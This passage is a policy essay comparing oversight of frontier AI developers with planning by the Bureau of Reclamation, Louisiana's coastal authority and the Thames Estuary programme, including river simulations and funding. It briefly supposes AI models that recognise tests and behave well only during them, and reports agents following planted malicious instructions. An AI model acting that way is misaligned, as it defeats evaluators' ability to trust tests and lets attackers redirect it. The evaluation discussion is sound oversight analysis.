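Legislators can reject CPRA's plan, and judges can overturn Interior's. Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, has a different kind of check. Fortune described the company's unusual structure in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold that share through their own company.

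Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing the vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although an amendment could change it.

Anthropic's governance structure gives public shareholders almost no control, which is arguably its appeal. If Anthropic held back an AI model for six months and its share price fell, investors could sell their shares, but they could not replace the board with people who would release the model. This is because trustees with no direct stake in the share price would have chosen most of the directors. Few public companies have such strong protection against pressure from investors.

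The trust does not make Anthropic accountable to the public, though. A Louisiana voter who thinks CPRA has sacrificed a town can complain to a legislator who votes on the plan, but someone who thinks Anthropic has released a dangerous model has no equivalent representative. The trustees may consider that person's interests but do not have to answer to them. A stock market listing brings disclosure duties and the risk of investor lawsuits, but these are mainly meant to protect investors. The trust also cannot remove the company's need for customers, who pay for much of the computing its research requires.

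The voluntary pact that President Trump and the developers signed on September 29 covers more companies. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; Elon Musk; and the heads of Google, Meta and the chip company Nvidia, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Each company promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor assess whether they worked, and create a board committee to study the results.

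These are sensible steps, and some are familiar from company accounting. But an auditor may check whether a control works without checking whether it is strict enough. If a developer's rule allows it to release a model after one day of testing, an auditor can confirm that the developer tested for a day. The reports also go to a committee of the company's own board, which can act on them but is not a public body like a court or a legislature.

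Trump called his voluntary safety pact with AI CEOs "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also reports his plan for a ten-person board. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him telling reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other".

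Rivals have a motive to watch each other closely. The seven Colorado basin states have done so for a century, and each can describe the others' faults in detail. Yet they never reached a deal, and the Interior Secretary had to decide for them. The AI pact has no one in the Secretary's position, though it leaves room for one with the line "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law. Amodei, standing beside the president, said that how to deal with the risks was still under discussion.

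### The case for leaving it to the builders

Some people think that only those who build AI systems know enough to govern them. This view reflects more than corporate self-interest, because much of what anyone knows about a new AI model comes from running it, and the developer runs it first. The failures that led OpenAI to withdraw its long-running model in July came to light because employees were using it for real work. An official with a checklist would probably have missed them because the checklist did not yet cover such failures.

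Developers can also act faster than governance bodies. A person at OpenAI was looking at the September incident within about 18 minutes, whereas AISI and CAISI see a new model only when its developer lets them. A regulator that knows less than the company might demand expensive precautions against the wrong danger and leave everyone less safe.

Even the water cases lend this view some support, because expertise and control often belong together. Reclamation operates the dams and also writes much of the analysis behind the rules for them, and few people would want an agency that had never run a dam to write that analysis.

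The developers' conduct in 2026 also supports their side. OpenAI withdrew one model from its staff, interrupted training in August, held back its largest planned run and stopped again in September. As far as its published reasons show, it did all this under its own rules. A company that cared only about the next quarter's sales would have kept going.

### The case against a planner that lives on sales

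The opposing view is compatible with the developers being knowledgeable and honest. An irrigation district, a local body that takes water from a river and delivers it to farms, may have excellent engineers who know every canal and gate. But the farmers pay it to deliver water. If the district ran the whole Colorado River, it would probably find good technical reasons to cut Las Vegas's supply rather than the farmers'.

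Something similar happened among the basin states. All seven had competent lawyers and water managers, yet each side read the 1922 compact in its own favour. Their expertise did not settle the dispute, because both sides had something to lose.

A developer is in a similar position when it weighs a danger to other people against its own launch date. OpenAI's founders once acknowledged this. In 2017, Altman said the organisation was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposes weakening the nonprofit's control, quotes him. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the nonprofit's power to override commercial interests, and also supported public standards for when a developer should stop a training run.

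The company's present leaders do not really defend pure self-governance either. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that frontier developers "largely set their own rules", and called the result a fragmented system of "private governance". Lehane wanted mandatory federal rules for the few companies at the frontier, including his own. It is his job to influence governments, and asking for a law carries little risk while Congress has yet to pass one. But he also endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to endorse.

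SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports Altman's worry that a few companies could end up controlling AI and leave everyone else without a say. On November 30, he and Brockman proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would find it hard to keep to such a limit alone, because its competitors could exceed it.

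OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against the irrigation argument, because they slowed the company down in a race. But of the two training pauses with known lengths, one lasted two weeks and the other eleven days, and both followed incidents that threatened OpenAI as well as other people. A company has ordinary business reasons to keep its software out of other people's computers. A harder test would be a danger that fell almost entirely on outsiders and a delay long enough for a competitor to take the lead. The hold on OpenAI's largest run may have come closer to that, though the company alone decided how long it should last.

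The two views can be reconciled because understanding a system and making the final decisions about its use are separate jobs. Irrigation districts give data to the Bureau of Reclamation and operate their own canals, but they don't decide how much water Nevada gets. A developer could likewise supply the evidence and carry out the stop while someone else set the conditions for a restart. The developers' strongest point would then be that whoever sets those conditions needs engineers good enough to understand the evidence, and most governments would currently struggle to find them.

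The builders' knowledge also has a limit that is often overlooked. OpenAI knows better than anyone how Astra behaved in its tests, but it has no such advantage in judging how a six-month delay or a licensing rule would affect hospitals, competitors or foreign governments. Similarly, an engineer at Glen Canyon can predict how far Lake Powell will fall if the gates stay open, but needs a simulation model to find which set of rules would still work through another twenty dry years.

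## Simulation models that test a policy against many futures

To test a set of rules for its dams, Reclamation needs to know how full the reservoirs are and how much water will flow into them. Engineers can measure the reservoirs, but nobody knows how much water the river will carry over the next thirty years. The agency's analysts therefore create hundreds of possible sequences of river flow, called *traces*, and test every set of rules against all of them.

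### Building 400 possible rivers

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), an appendix to the draft environmental study, explains how the analysts put together 400 traces from five collections:

| Collection | Traces used | Where the flows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Stress Test | 36 | River flows from 1988 to 2023, replayed from different starting years |
| CMIP5-LOCA | 64 | Climate projections, converted into river flow |
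| Drying with Variability | 100 | Past flows with a downward trend and larger swings |
| Paleo Drought Resampled | 50 of 100 | Reshuffled years from a drought of 1576 to 1600, reconstructed from tree rings |
| CMIP3 Paleo-Conditioned | 150 of 5,600 | Flows from older climate projections, in wet and dry patterns taken from tree rings |

Researchers at Utah State University helped create the Drying with Variability collection after examining the traces Reclamation already used. None of the existing collections combined a long decline in flow with swings between wet and dry years at least as large as today's. Planners who relied on them could have missed a future that many hydrologists take seriously.

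The analysts kept all 200 traces in the Stress Test, CMIP5-LOCA and Drying with Variability collections. To fill gaps in this set, they described each trace with 13 statistics, such as its driest single year and its wettest five-year period, and used an algorithm to find the candidate trace least like any already in the set. They added that trace and repeated the search until they had 400.

This procedure produces a varied set of traces that is not a representative sample of what is likely to happen. Their average flows range from about 8 to 20 million acre-feet a year. About half are drier than the average since 1988, and about a tenth fall below 11 million acre-feet, which is drier than any ten-year period on record.

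Choosing the traces also takes judgment. Before the last round of selection, the analysts threw out 996 of the 5,600 CMIP3 traces because they doubted the very high flows in them. Someone who expected a wetter river could object. Keeping more wet traces would probably have raised the scores of all the plans for keeping reservoir levels up, though it might not have changed their ranking.

### Inside the river model

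Reclamation feeds the traces into the Colorado River Simulation System (CRSS), which it developed in the 1980s. The first version ran on a mainframe, and programmers had written the dam rules into the code, so trying a different rule was hard. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *CRSS Model Documentation* (2026), the agency joined the University of Colorado and the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1994 to develop RiverWare, software in which users can change the rules without rewriting the rest of the program. Reclamation had moved CRSS into RiverWare by 1996.

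CRSS covers 15 reservoirs and about 359 water users. It works one month at a time, and for each reservoir the basic calculation is simple bookkeeping:

water next month = water this month + inflow − releases − evaporation and other losses

The dam rules determine the releases and the cuts in supply. Under Enhanced Coordination, one of the options in the study, the Lower Basin's cuts begin when Lake Powell and Lake Mead together are 60% full. They start at 1.3 million acre-feet a year and rise in a straight line to 3 million when the lakes are 30% full, so the cut at 45% full is 2.15 million. The program applies the rule and works out how much water remains for each of the 408 months through the end of 2060.

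The lake levels and river flows then go into other simulation models, which estimate electricity generation, water temperature, dust and the spread of smallmouth bass, among other things. The draft study contained more than 100 analyses of robustness and vulnerability, covering 17 kinds of resource. The Bureau of Reclamation needed outside experts to help decide what counted as acceptable for many of them, and it reports three to six meetings for each one.

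People trust CRSS partly because they can compare it with a real river. In 2023 Reclamation found that it needed to reduce bias in the program's estimates of water use in the Upper Basin. Modellers changed the program to limit the water available to farms there, and calibrated the limit against historical stream gauge readings, which anyone who doubts the new version can also look at.

CRSS simplifies the river, and the Bureau of Reclamation recommends it for comparing options, a more modest use than forecasting. Alongside the main results, the final study includes five analyses of how those results change with disputed assumptions, such as future water use in the Upper Basin and deliveries to Mexico.

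### Why the draft had 1,200 futures and the final study 400

The draft study, published in January 2026, ran each trace from three starting points. The analysts did not know how full the reservoirs would be at the end of 2026, so they used a low, a middle and a high estimate. Each combination of a trace and a starting point counted as one future, so the 400 traces gave 1,200 futures.

The final study, published in July, reports results for 400 futures. The abstract of a talk about the study (RiverWare, 2026) also gives 400 traces for each option. The lower number would be expected if the analysts ran each trace from a single starting point, which would make sense so close to the end of 2026. It does not mean that Reclamation dropped two-thirds of its possible river flows.

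The draft's starting points were also out of date. They came from November 2024 projections and put Lake Powell at 3,511, 3,574 or 3,629 feet at the end of 2026. After a dry 2025, the highest was above the whole range of newer projections, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *CRSS Initial Conditions* (2026). By August 2026 the lake stood at about 3,520 feet. Two-thirds of the draft's futures used the middle or high starting point, so they began with far more water in Lake Powell than it was likely to hold.

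That mistake is awkward for a method meant to cope with uncertainty, but it is understandable. The analysts had finished many of the river simulations by December 2024 because other teams needed the results for their own work on subjects such as fish and power. A long chain of simulation models takes time to run, and conditions keep changing while it runs.

### Which rules keep the lakes up

The final study compares the options on several goals. The table shows the results for two of them and the largest cut each option allows in the Lower Basin (with an assumed share for Mexico). If the ten-year average flow is at or below the figure in the last column, Lake Powell would probably drop under 3,500 feet at least once by 2036. Flows and cuts are in millions of acre-feet a year.

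| Option | Largest cut | Futures with Powell always above 3,500 feet | Futures with Mead always above 975 feet | Flow that endangers Powell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 4% | 32% | 19.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 62% | 11.9 |
| Supply Driven (two versions) | 2.1 | 35% | 69% or 81% | 12.5 |
| Interior's choice, as simulated | 3.6 | 58% | 72% | 10.1 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 74% | 9.3 |
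| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 77% | 8.1 |

The percentages measure robustness between 2027 and 2039. Doing little would be a very bad idea, because under No Action Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet throughout that period in only 4% of the futures. The results also depend on more than the size of the cuts. Enhanced Coordination has a smaller maximum cut than Interior's choice but protects Powell better, partly because it releases less water from Glen Canyon Dam in dry conditions.

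The last column comes from *vulnerability analysis*, a search for the conditions in which a plan fails. In the draft study, the analysts calculated 15 statistics for every future, such as the average flow in its driest ten years. A machine-learning algorithm then looked for the threshold in each statistic that best separated the futures in which a plan met its goal from those in which it did not. The analysts aimed for the plan to meet its goal in about 90% of the futures on the "safe" side of the threshold and fail in the rest.

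A threshold is useful because people can compare it with a river they know. The driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million acre-feet a year. A drought like that would probably bring Lake Powell below 3,500 feet under Basic Coordination, but not under Interior's choice, where the average would have to fall to 10.1 million or less. Under No Action, the lake is in danger of dropping below that level at an average of 19.6 million, and every ten-year period since 1906 has been drier than that.

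Officials can use this information without agreeing on the probability of a drought. An Arizona official and a Colorado official may disagree about the climate and still accept that a plan should survive a repeat of 2012 to 2021. But a standard based on history can change. The Bureau of Reclamation expects the ten years to 2026 to average about 11.5 million acre-feet, which would be a new record low.

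The two measures do not always agree. Supply Driven keeps Powell's water level up in more futures than Basic Coordination does, but a milder drought can endanger the reservoir under Supply Driven in the first ten years. The percentages cover 13 years and the thresholds only ten, and they summarise the results in different ways. A reader who saw only one column could misjudge which option was safer.

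### Why Interior did not choose the highest score

Interior chose a framework that scored 58% for robustness at Lake Powell, although Maximum Operational Flexibility scored 94%. Protecting the lake leaves some users with less water, and the options that scored highest for Powell had other disadvantages. Maximum Operational Flexibility could take up to 4 million acre-feet a year from water users in the Lower Basin and Mexico, and both it and Enhanced Coordination assumed contributions from the Upper Basin.

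The conflict is sharpest in the driest futures, where the river averages less than 10 million acre-feet a year. In these futures, Interior's choice keeps Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in 62% of months, compared with 87% for Maximum Operational Flexibility and 20% for Basic Coordination. Even the three most protective options leave Lake Mead below 975 feet in 49% to 59% of months.

The Bureau of Reclamation itself, not an algorithm, concluded that Interior's choice "appropriately balances the tradeoffs". CRSS can show how much water Arizona would lose to keep a lake ten feet higher, but whether that is worth it is a political question. Reclamation's *Description of Alternatives* (2026) also gives reasons for the choice that have little to do with robustness scores, such as leaving room for the states to reach a deal later.

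The choice of goals is political too. Reclamation watches the 3,500-foot line because it gives a small margin above the level at which Glen Canyon Dam stops generating electricity. The *Conservation Groups' Joint Comment Letter* on the draft warned against an approach that keeps the system barely operating while "allowing unmanaged harm". A plan that meets its goals for lake levels can still harm a canyon, a fishery or a town.

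The 58% also depends on rules the analysts made up. Interior has settled only the framework's outer limits, so they had no definite rules to simulate for the years after 2028 and tested a plausible set within those limits. Future officials could do better or worse within the same limits.

A good simulation is not much help if its users make the wrong assumptions about the river. Reclamation had also used a version of CRSS for the 2007 rules, and its earlier planning relied on ordinary risk percentages. The agency now says that such percentages did not convey the real danger and contributed to weak protection against the drought.

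### Letting opponents run the same model

Reclamation put a version of CRSS online in November 2023, rather than keeping the model to itself and giving the states only the results. *The Colorado River Basin Post-2026 Operations Exploration Tool* (Smith and Bonham, 2025) describes a website where anyone could register, design a set of dam rules and run it in the agency's own model. Users could combine seven ways of setting releases from Lake Powell with eight ways of setting deliveries to the Lower Basin, and adjust dozens of details within each of the 56 combinations.

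A state might not want its rivals to know which compromises it was considering, so the designers used an optimisation program to fill the website with a large starting collection of strategies. This gave some "cover" to users who added their own anonymously. Reclamation also ran training sessions for states, tribes, cities, farmers and Mexico.

By November 2025, 791 people had registered. Users had entered more than 500 strategies by the time the website closed in March 2026. The website played a major role in the design of one official option, Maximum Operational Flexibility, which came from a proposal by conservation groups. The National Park Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service also used it to help shape another official option, Enhanced Coordination.

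Reclamation also simulated the states' own proposals, which the Upper and Lower Basins had submitted separately in 2024 and early 2025, and concluded that neither offered an adequate basis for running the two reservoirs together. This is one of the more useful applications of a shared simulation model, because it is harder for negotiators to call a plan fair and workable after everyone has seen the reservoir run dry in the simulation.

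The seven states still did not reach a deal. They could agree fairly well on what a given cut would do to Lake Mead while disagreeing about who should take it. A simulation model can narrow a dispute to the parties' conflicting interests, which were a large part of the dispute on the Colorado.

### Louisiana: simulating a coast, then choosing projects

Louisiana's coast is harder to simulate than a river. River models mostly track water, but CPRA also has to account for land that moves, sinks and washes away, and for levees that can push floodwater from one place towards another.

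CPRA's analysts begin with a landscape model that divides the coast into areas and calculates how water, salt, sediment and plants change in each over 50 years. The analysts run it once without any new projects and again with a project, such as a rebuilt marsh. The difference in land between the two runs is the land the project would create or save. They repeat this for a lower and a higher rate of environmental change, including sea level rise.

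The analysts then feed the simulated coast into models of storm surge and waves, because losing marshes gives a hurricane a clearer path inland. A flood damage model takes the resulting water levels, allows for the chance that levees fail, and estimates the damage to homes and other property. The analysts combine the results for many possible storms into an expected annual damage, weighting each storm by how often they think it would occur. CPRA uses probabilities for storms but treats the pace of sea level rise, which is much harder to estimate, as a set of separate scenarios.

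At this point CPRA has a long list of projects, each with a cost and an estimate of its benefits, and cannot afford them all. RAND built a Planning Tool to help choose. In simplified form, it solves this problem:

choose the projects that make total benefit as large as possible, while total cost ≤ budget

In an invented example, a planner has $6 billion and three possible projects. Project A costs $4 billion and saves 10 square miles of land, B costs $3 billion and saves 8, and C costs $3 billion and saves 7. A saves the most land of any single project, but choosing it leaves only $2 billion, too little for B or C. B and C together use the full budget and save 15 square miles. With hundreds of projects, two goals and limits on things like sediment, nobody could reliably find the best combination by hand.

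Adding up the projects' separate effects can mislead, though, because two marsh projects may need the same limited supply of mud, or one may shelter the other. CPRA's analysts therefore run the chosen projects again, this time together, in the landscape model to check how the whole plan performs. The state also has hundreds of monitoring stations in its wetlands, so the modellers can compare their simulated marshes with real ones.

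Louisiana tests far fewer futures than Reclamation, partly because simulating a changing coast in detail takes much longer than balancing the water in 15 reservoirs. Louisiana has chosen a detailed picture of a few futures, while Reclamation accepts a rougher picture so that it can test hundreds.

### The Thames: how much sea level rise can a plan take?

The planners of the Thames Estuary 2100 Plan tested sea level rises by 2100 of between 90 cm and an extreme of 2.7 metres. They could not say how likely the extreme was. Building for it straight away would have been expensive and possibly pointless, but ignoring it would have been reckless in a city like London.

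They got around this by using simulations of water levels in the estuary to find out how much sea level rise each package of measures could cope with. The packages contained measures such as higher walls, changes to the Thames Barrier or an entirely new barrier. The result for each package is a height, which does not depend on when the sea reaches it.

Planners bring in dates only when they ask how long a package will last. Suppose a package can protect against another metre of sea level rise, and the sea rises at a steady rate (a simplification, because the rise is speeding up). At 90 cm a century, the package lasts about 111 years. At 2.7 metres a century, it lasts about 37. If a replacement takes 15 years to plan and build, work would have to start within about 96 years in the first case and 22 in the second.

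Planners can therefore begin with measures that are useful in either case, keep land free for a new barrier, and watch how fast the sea is rising before they commit to the rest. This requires much less computing than Reclamation's 400 traces. The approach works because nearly everything that matters to the Thames defences can be expressed as a water level, whereas AI has no single quantity like that.

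### What happens when experts dispute one number

All three agencies make a table like the one of plans and weather for the summer fair, and they use simulation models to fill in its cells. Much depends on people trusting those numbers, which is easy to overlook.

Suppose a government is comparing three policies for frontier AI. P1 requires companies to publish their safety rules, P2 requires outside testing before release, and P3 limits the size of training runs. Analysts score each policy out of 100 in four futures. In the fourth, AI models have learned to recognise tests and behave well only during them. The scores are invented.

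| Policy | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress | Fast progress, models recognise tests | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: publish rules | 90 | 80 | 30 | 20 | 35 |
| P2: outside testing | 70 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| P3: limit training | 50 | 50 | 50 | 55 | 40 |

The best scores in the four futures are 90, 80, 60 and 55. P2 falls short of them by 20, 10, 0 and 5, so its largest regret is 20. P1's largest regret is 35, in the last future, and P3's is 40, in the first. Under the minimax regret rule, the government should choose P2 and require outside testing.

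Suppose some experts think outside testing would be nearly useless against AI models that recognise tests, so they give P2 a score of 10 in the last future instead of 50. P2's regret there becomes 55 − 10 = 45. P1's largest regret is still 35, so changing one of the twelve scores switches the recommendation from compulsory testing (P2) to publishing some documents (P1).

P2 remains the best choice as long as its score in that cell is above 20, because its regret there is then less than 35. The experts therefore only need to agree on whether the score is above 20. If one expert says 30 and another says 60, P2 is still the best choice. If one says 10 and another says 50, they need some way to find out who is right.

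If two engineers on the Colorado disagree about how far Lake Powell would fall after a year of low flow, they can look at the shape of the reservoir and at what happened in other dry years. Methods for deep uncertainty let planners avoid putting odds on the futures in the table's columns, but planners still have to fill in the cells by estimating how each policy would do in each future.

### AI testers have gauges but no river model

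AISI and CAISSI mostly measure what existing AI models can do, which is closer to reading a stream gauge than to simulating a river. A gauge measures the flow at one point today. Nobody could build or check CRSS without gauges, but they cannot show what would happen to Lake Mead if Arizona took less water.

AISI's Inspect software gives an AI model a set of tasks, records what it does and scores the results. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute reported that AI models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from about one in ten in early 2024. These measurements are valuable to governments, but they don't predict how a licensing rule would change the number of successful cyberattacks.

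The American center has done similar work. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted where the agents would encounter them. The center is no longer publishing such reports in 2026, so outsiders have fewer measurements of AI systems. They also lack a simulation model like the ones water agencies use for rivers.

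NIST publishes the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing risks, and offers Dioptra, software for testing how well AI models withstand attacks. A company can learn a lot about its own product by following the guide carefully, but the guide does not include a simulation of what would happen if the whole industry, or only half of it, did the same.

To predict a policy's effect from a test of an AI model, an analyst would also have to estimate how people will respond. If the model can help someone break into a computer network, the analyst would have to estimate how many people will try, how quickly defenders will use similar models to repair their systems, and whether criminals will use a model from another country if a government delays the release. Each of these answers affects the others, and none comes from testing one AI model in isolation.

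Better tests could still settle some of the disputed cells. In the example above, the argument about P2 depended on whether testers can catch an AI model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, which testers can study directly. Cells that depend on how companies, governments and criminals would react to a rule are harder to settle.

### Simulations of AI progress and AI races

Some researchers have begun to build the missing part. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, released GATE, a simulation model with three parts connected in a loop. Investment pays for computing power, which together with better algorithms makes AI more capable. More capable AI takes over a growing share of the tasks in the economy. The economy then grows, which provides more money to invest, and the calculation repeats.

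Like CRSS, GATE lets users change the assumptions and see how the results differ. On its website, they can test what happens if automation turns out to need much more computing power, for instance. But GATE is mainly a simulation of economic growth. It includes nothing like a pre-release testing rule or an incident-reporting law, so a regulator could not use it to compare the policies in the table.

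Its results also show why checking matters. Under the standard assumptions, it is worth investing far more in AI than companies were investing at the time. Companies may have been too cautious, or the simulation may leave out obstacles that investors know about. Epoch AI presents GATE as a way to explore how the parts interact, which is sensible because no economy has yet automated most of its work, so there is no real outcome to compare with the simulation.

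Game theorists have come closer to simulating policy. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) describes an idealised race in which each developer can either be careful or cut corners, which is faster but risks disaster. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has worked better so far. In the simulation, regulation is most useful in a middle range of risk, where cutting corners benefits each developer but harms the group. When the risk is very high, developers already have reason to be careful, and when it is very low, a rule may only slow down useful work.

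This model is helpful for thinking about when a rule is needed, but a regulator can't use it to determine where the real AI industry falls. The need for a rule depends on the risk of disaster and the size of the prize, and the researchers chose values for both to explore the possibilities rather than estimating them from real companies. The equivalent on the Colorado would be describing how a reservoir fills and empties without measuring any particular reservoir.

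More recent work replaces the simple players with language models. In *Do LLMs Trust AI Regulation?* (2025), Buscemi and colleagues had language models play users, developers and regulators, and found them less trusting and cooperative than the players in standard game theory. This makes the simulated players more lifelike in some respects, but a model's output is only a guess at how a regulator would behave, and researchers would need to compare it with the behaviour of real regulators before anyone relied on it.

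Validation is the main difficulty with all of these. Reclamation has more than a century of river flow records and decades of experience with its dams. It can change a rule in the simulation, make the same change on the river and see whether the lake level responds as expected. The main AI laws are at most a few years old, and the AI models they cover change faster than anyone can collect data on the effects, so a simulation that fitted the industry in 2024 might be useless by 2026.

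Supporters of decision making under deep uncertainty reasonably reply that a simulation model can be useful without being right about the future. Analysts could run several rival simulations of the AI industry, each with different assumptions, and look for policies that do tolerably well in all of them. They could also find out which assumptions change the answer, as with the score of 20 in the example, and spend their research money on studying those.

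However, rival simulations can share the same mistake. If all of them assume that developers obey the rules, for example, a policy may look robust in thousands of futures and fail as soon as one company breaks the rules. Reclamation's analysts noticed that none of their traces showed a river becoming drier while its flow still varied widely, because they had a long record of real rivers to compare the traces with. AI researchers would have much less evidence to help them find the futures their simulations leave out.

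## Funding: how much, for how long and who can cut it

An agency needs people who understand its simulation model, even in years when results aren't urgent. Reclamation has maintained its river model since the 1980s. If an agency loses its funding for two years, it may still own the software afterwards, but its modellers will probably have found other jobs.

A planner may therefore get more use from a small, dependable budget than from a large one that could be cut. A budget's usefulness depends on its size relative to the task, how many years of funding have been committed, where the money comes from and who can withdraw it. The table covers the last three.

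| Body | Committed for | Main source | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPRA | Oil spill money to 2031, much of the rest year by year | Settlements, offshore oil, federal and state funds | Legislators, except where a court order or the constitution protects the money |
| Reclamation | Mostly one year | Congress, water and power customers | Congress |
| Environment Agency | A few years at a time | The Treasury and local partners | Ministers |
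| AISI | Planned to March 2030 | The Treasury | Ministers |
| CAISSI | One year | Congress | Congress |
| EU AI Office | EU budget framework to 2027 | EU budget | EU governments and Parliament |
| Standards committees | No fixed term | Experts' employers | Each employer |
| Frontier developers | No fixed term | Customers and investors | Customers, investors and the company's own leaders |

### An oil spill that pays for marshes until 2031

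CPRA's board approved a $1.54 billion plan for the financial year that began in July 2026, according to Biz New Orleans' *CPRA Approves $1.54B Coastal Plan*. It covers 143 projects, 70 of them in construction. The draft of the previous year's plan, the Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Plan*, lists where the agency's money comes from:

| Source | Amount | Ends | Main restriction |
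|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore oil and gas revenue | Varies | Recurring | Louisiana's constitution reserves it for the coast |
| State mineral revenue | Varies | Recurring | Running costs and matching federal grants |
| Federal wetlands program | Varies | Recurring | Wetland projects, with 15% from the state |
| State budget surpluses | Varies | Only after good years | The coast is one of six permitted uses |
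| Oil spill: damage to nature | $5 billion | April 2031 | A group of trustees approves the restoration plans |
| Oil spill: criminal pleas | $1.27 billion | Fixed sum | Barrier islands and river diversions only |
| Oil spill: water pollution penalties | About $1 billion | Mostly April 2031 | Four funds, two run by a Gulf restoration council and two by the US Treasury |

The offshore revenue is the closest thing CPRA has to permanent income. The federal government shares some of what it earns from oil and gas in the Gulf with four states, and pays Louisiana each spring. Louisiana's constitution puts the state's share in a Coastal Protection Trust Fund. Legislators who wanted to spend it on roads would have to persuade voters to amend the constitution. But the amount still depends on oil and gas production and prices, and Congress could change the formula for sharing the revenue.

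The settlement money is more predictable, because no legislature has to renew it and it doesn't shrink when the oil price falls. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig released 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf. A federal court approved the main settlement in 2016. With earlier recoveries, it brought Louisiana about $8.7 billion, including compensation for economic losses, in yearly payments from 2017 to 2031. Restore the Mississippi River Delta, a coalition of conservation groups, estimates that $7 billion to $8 billion of this will go mainly to restoration projects in the master plan.

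Louisiana had a very good funding stream because of the 2010 oil spill, not because anyone had designed it to support long-term planning. CPRA had published its first master plan in 2007, so by the time of the spill it already had a list of projects and had designed some of them. Without that list, officials would have had to decide what to build while everyone with a claim on the money was lobbying them.

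CPRA's spending is less steady than its settlement income. The agency spends money only once the revenue it has projected arrives. In its draft plan for 2026, it expected to spend $1.70 billion in the 2027 financial year. The first draft for 2027 cut this to $1.27 billion, and the board then approved $1.54 billion. The approved plan counts money CPRA expects from other coastal settlements, which earlier projections left out.

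When legislators approve CPRA's annual plan, they *authorise*, or give permission for, the spending, as Restore the Mississippi River Delta explains. Committing the money is a separate step, called *appropriation*. Legislators accept or reject the plan as a whole, and the governor has no formal role in that vote.

The governor still has plenty of influence. In 2025 Governor Jeff Landry's administration cancelled two large projects to divert muddy river water into the marshes, after the state had spent roughly $700 million of oil spill money on them. The conservation coalition complains that the coast got nothing for the money. Dependable funding kept the agency from running short of cash, but those projects were still vulnerable to a change in political opinion.

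### A 50-year plan with five years of settlement money left

The master plan is based on an assumed budget of $50 billion over 50 years, or about $1 billion a year. CPRA acknowledges that it does not have the $50 billion. Its planners use the figure as a spending limit when they choose between projects.

The payments for damage to nature average about $330 million a year, more than a fifth of the 2027 plan, and end in April 2031. Because building takes time, CPRA may still have some settlement money to spend after that, but it will receive no new instalments.

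CPRA has more than 40 other funding sources, most of them small, restricted or shrinking, according to Restore the Mississippi River Delta's *Louisiana Coastal Master Plan*. The state must also pay part of the cost of big federal levee projects. It has not yet found the money for its share, and it can't use other money from Congress for this. The coalition wants more coastal spending, so it has a reason to stress the gap, but CPRA's own list has the same end date.

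The timing is awkward because spending on a sinking coast does more good the earlier it happens. CPRA will publish its next master plan in 2029, two years before the payments stop. So the agency usually cited as an example of stable funding has secure money for only a small part of the period it plans for.

### Reclamation's electricity money and its drought fund

Reclamation depends on Congress for most of its planning money, which Congress normally appropriates one year at a time. When legislators fail to agree, parts of the government close, as they did for 43 days in the autumn of 2025.

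Irrigation districts and cities also repay part of what the government spent on the agency's dams and canals, and utilities pay for the electricity. In 1956 Congress set up a fund that receives revenue from Glen Canyon Dam and other dams in the Upper Basin. Reclamation can use this money for operation and maintenance without waiting for a new appropriation every year.

This helps, but power revenue tends to fall in a drought, when the river needs the most attention. When Lake Powell is lower, less water flows through the turbines, and with less force. If the lake falls too low to generate electricity, Reclamation has none to sell but still has to look after the dam.

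Congress responded to the drought partly with a one-off $4 billion for Reclamation in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, with priority for the Colorado. Reclamation used much of it to pay farmers, cities and tribes to leave water in the river system. It had until September 30, 2026 to commit the money, and operations under the new river guidelines began the next day. Farmers are much more willing to use less water when they are paid than when they are ordered to, so the compulsory cuts may become harder to enforce without a new fund.

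A planning agency also needs staff to use its money. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed many recently hired federal workers and offered others months of paid leave if they agreed to resign. Reclamation lost people both ways, and neither required Congress to vote for a smaller planning team. The agency still finished its Colorado study in 2026, which suggests that it kept enough of the staff it needed for that job. The losses may cause problems later, when it has to update the simulations every two years.

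### England's flood money comes a few years at a time

The Treasury usually sets departments' budgets for several years at once in a spending review, so the Environment Agency can sign contracts for a flood wall without worrying that Parliament will stop the work the next spring. In October 2025 ministers promised at least £10.5 billion for flood defences across England by 2036. Funding for the years beyond the current spending review is a political promise, which a later government could break without repealing any law.

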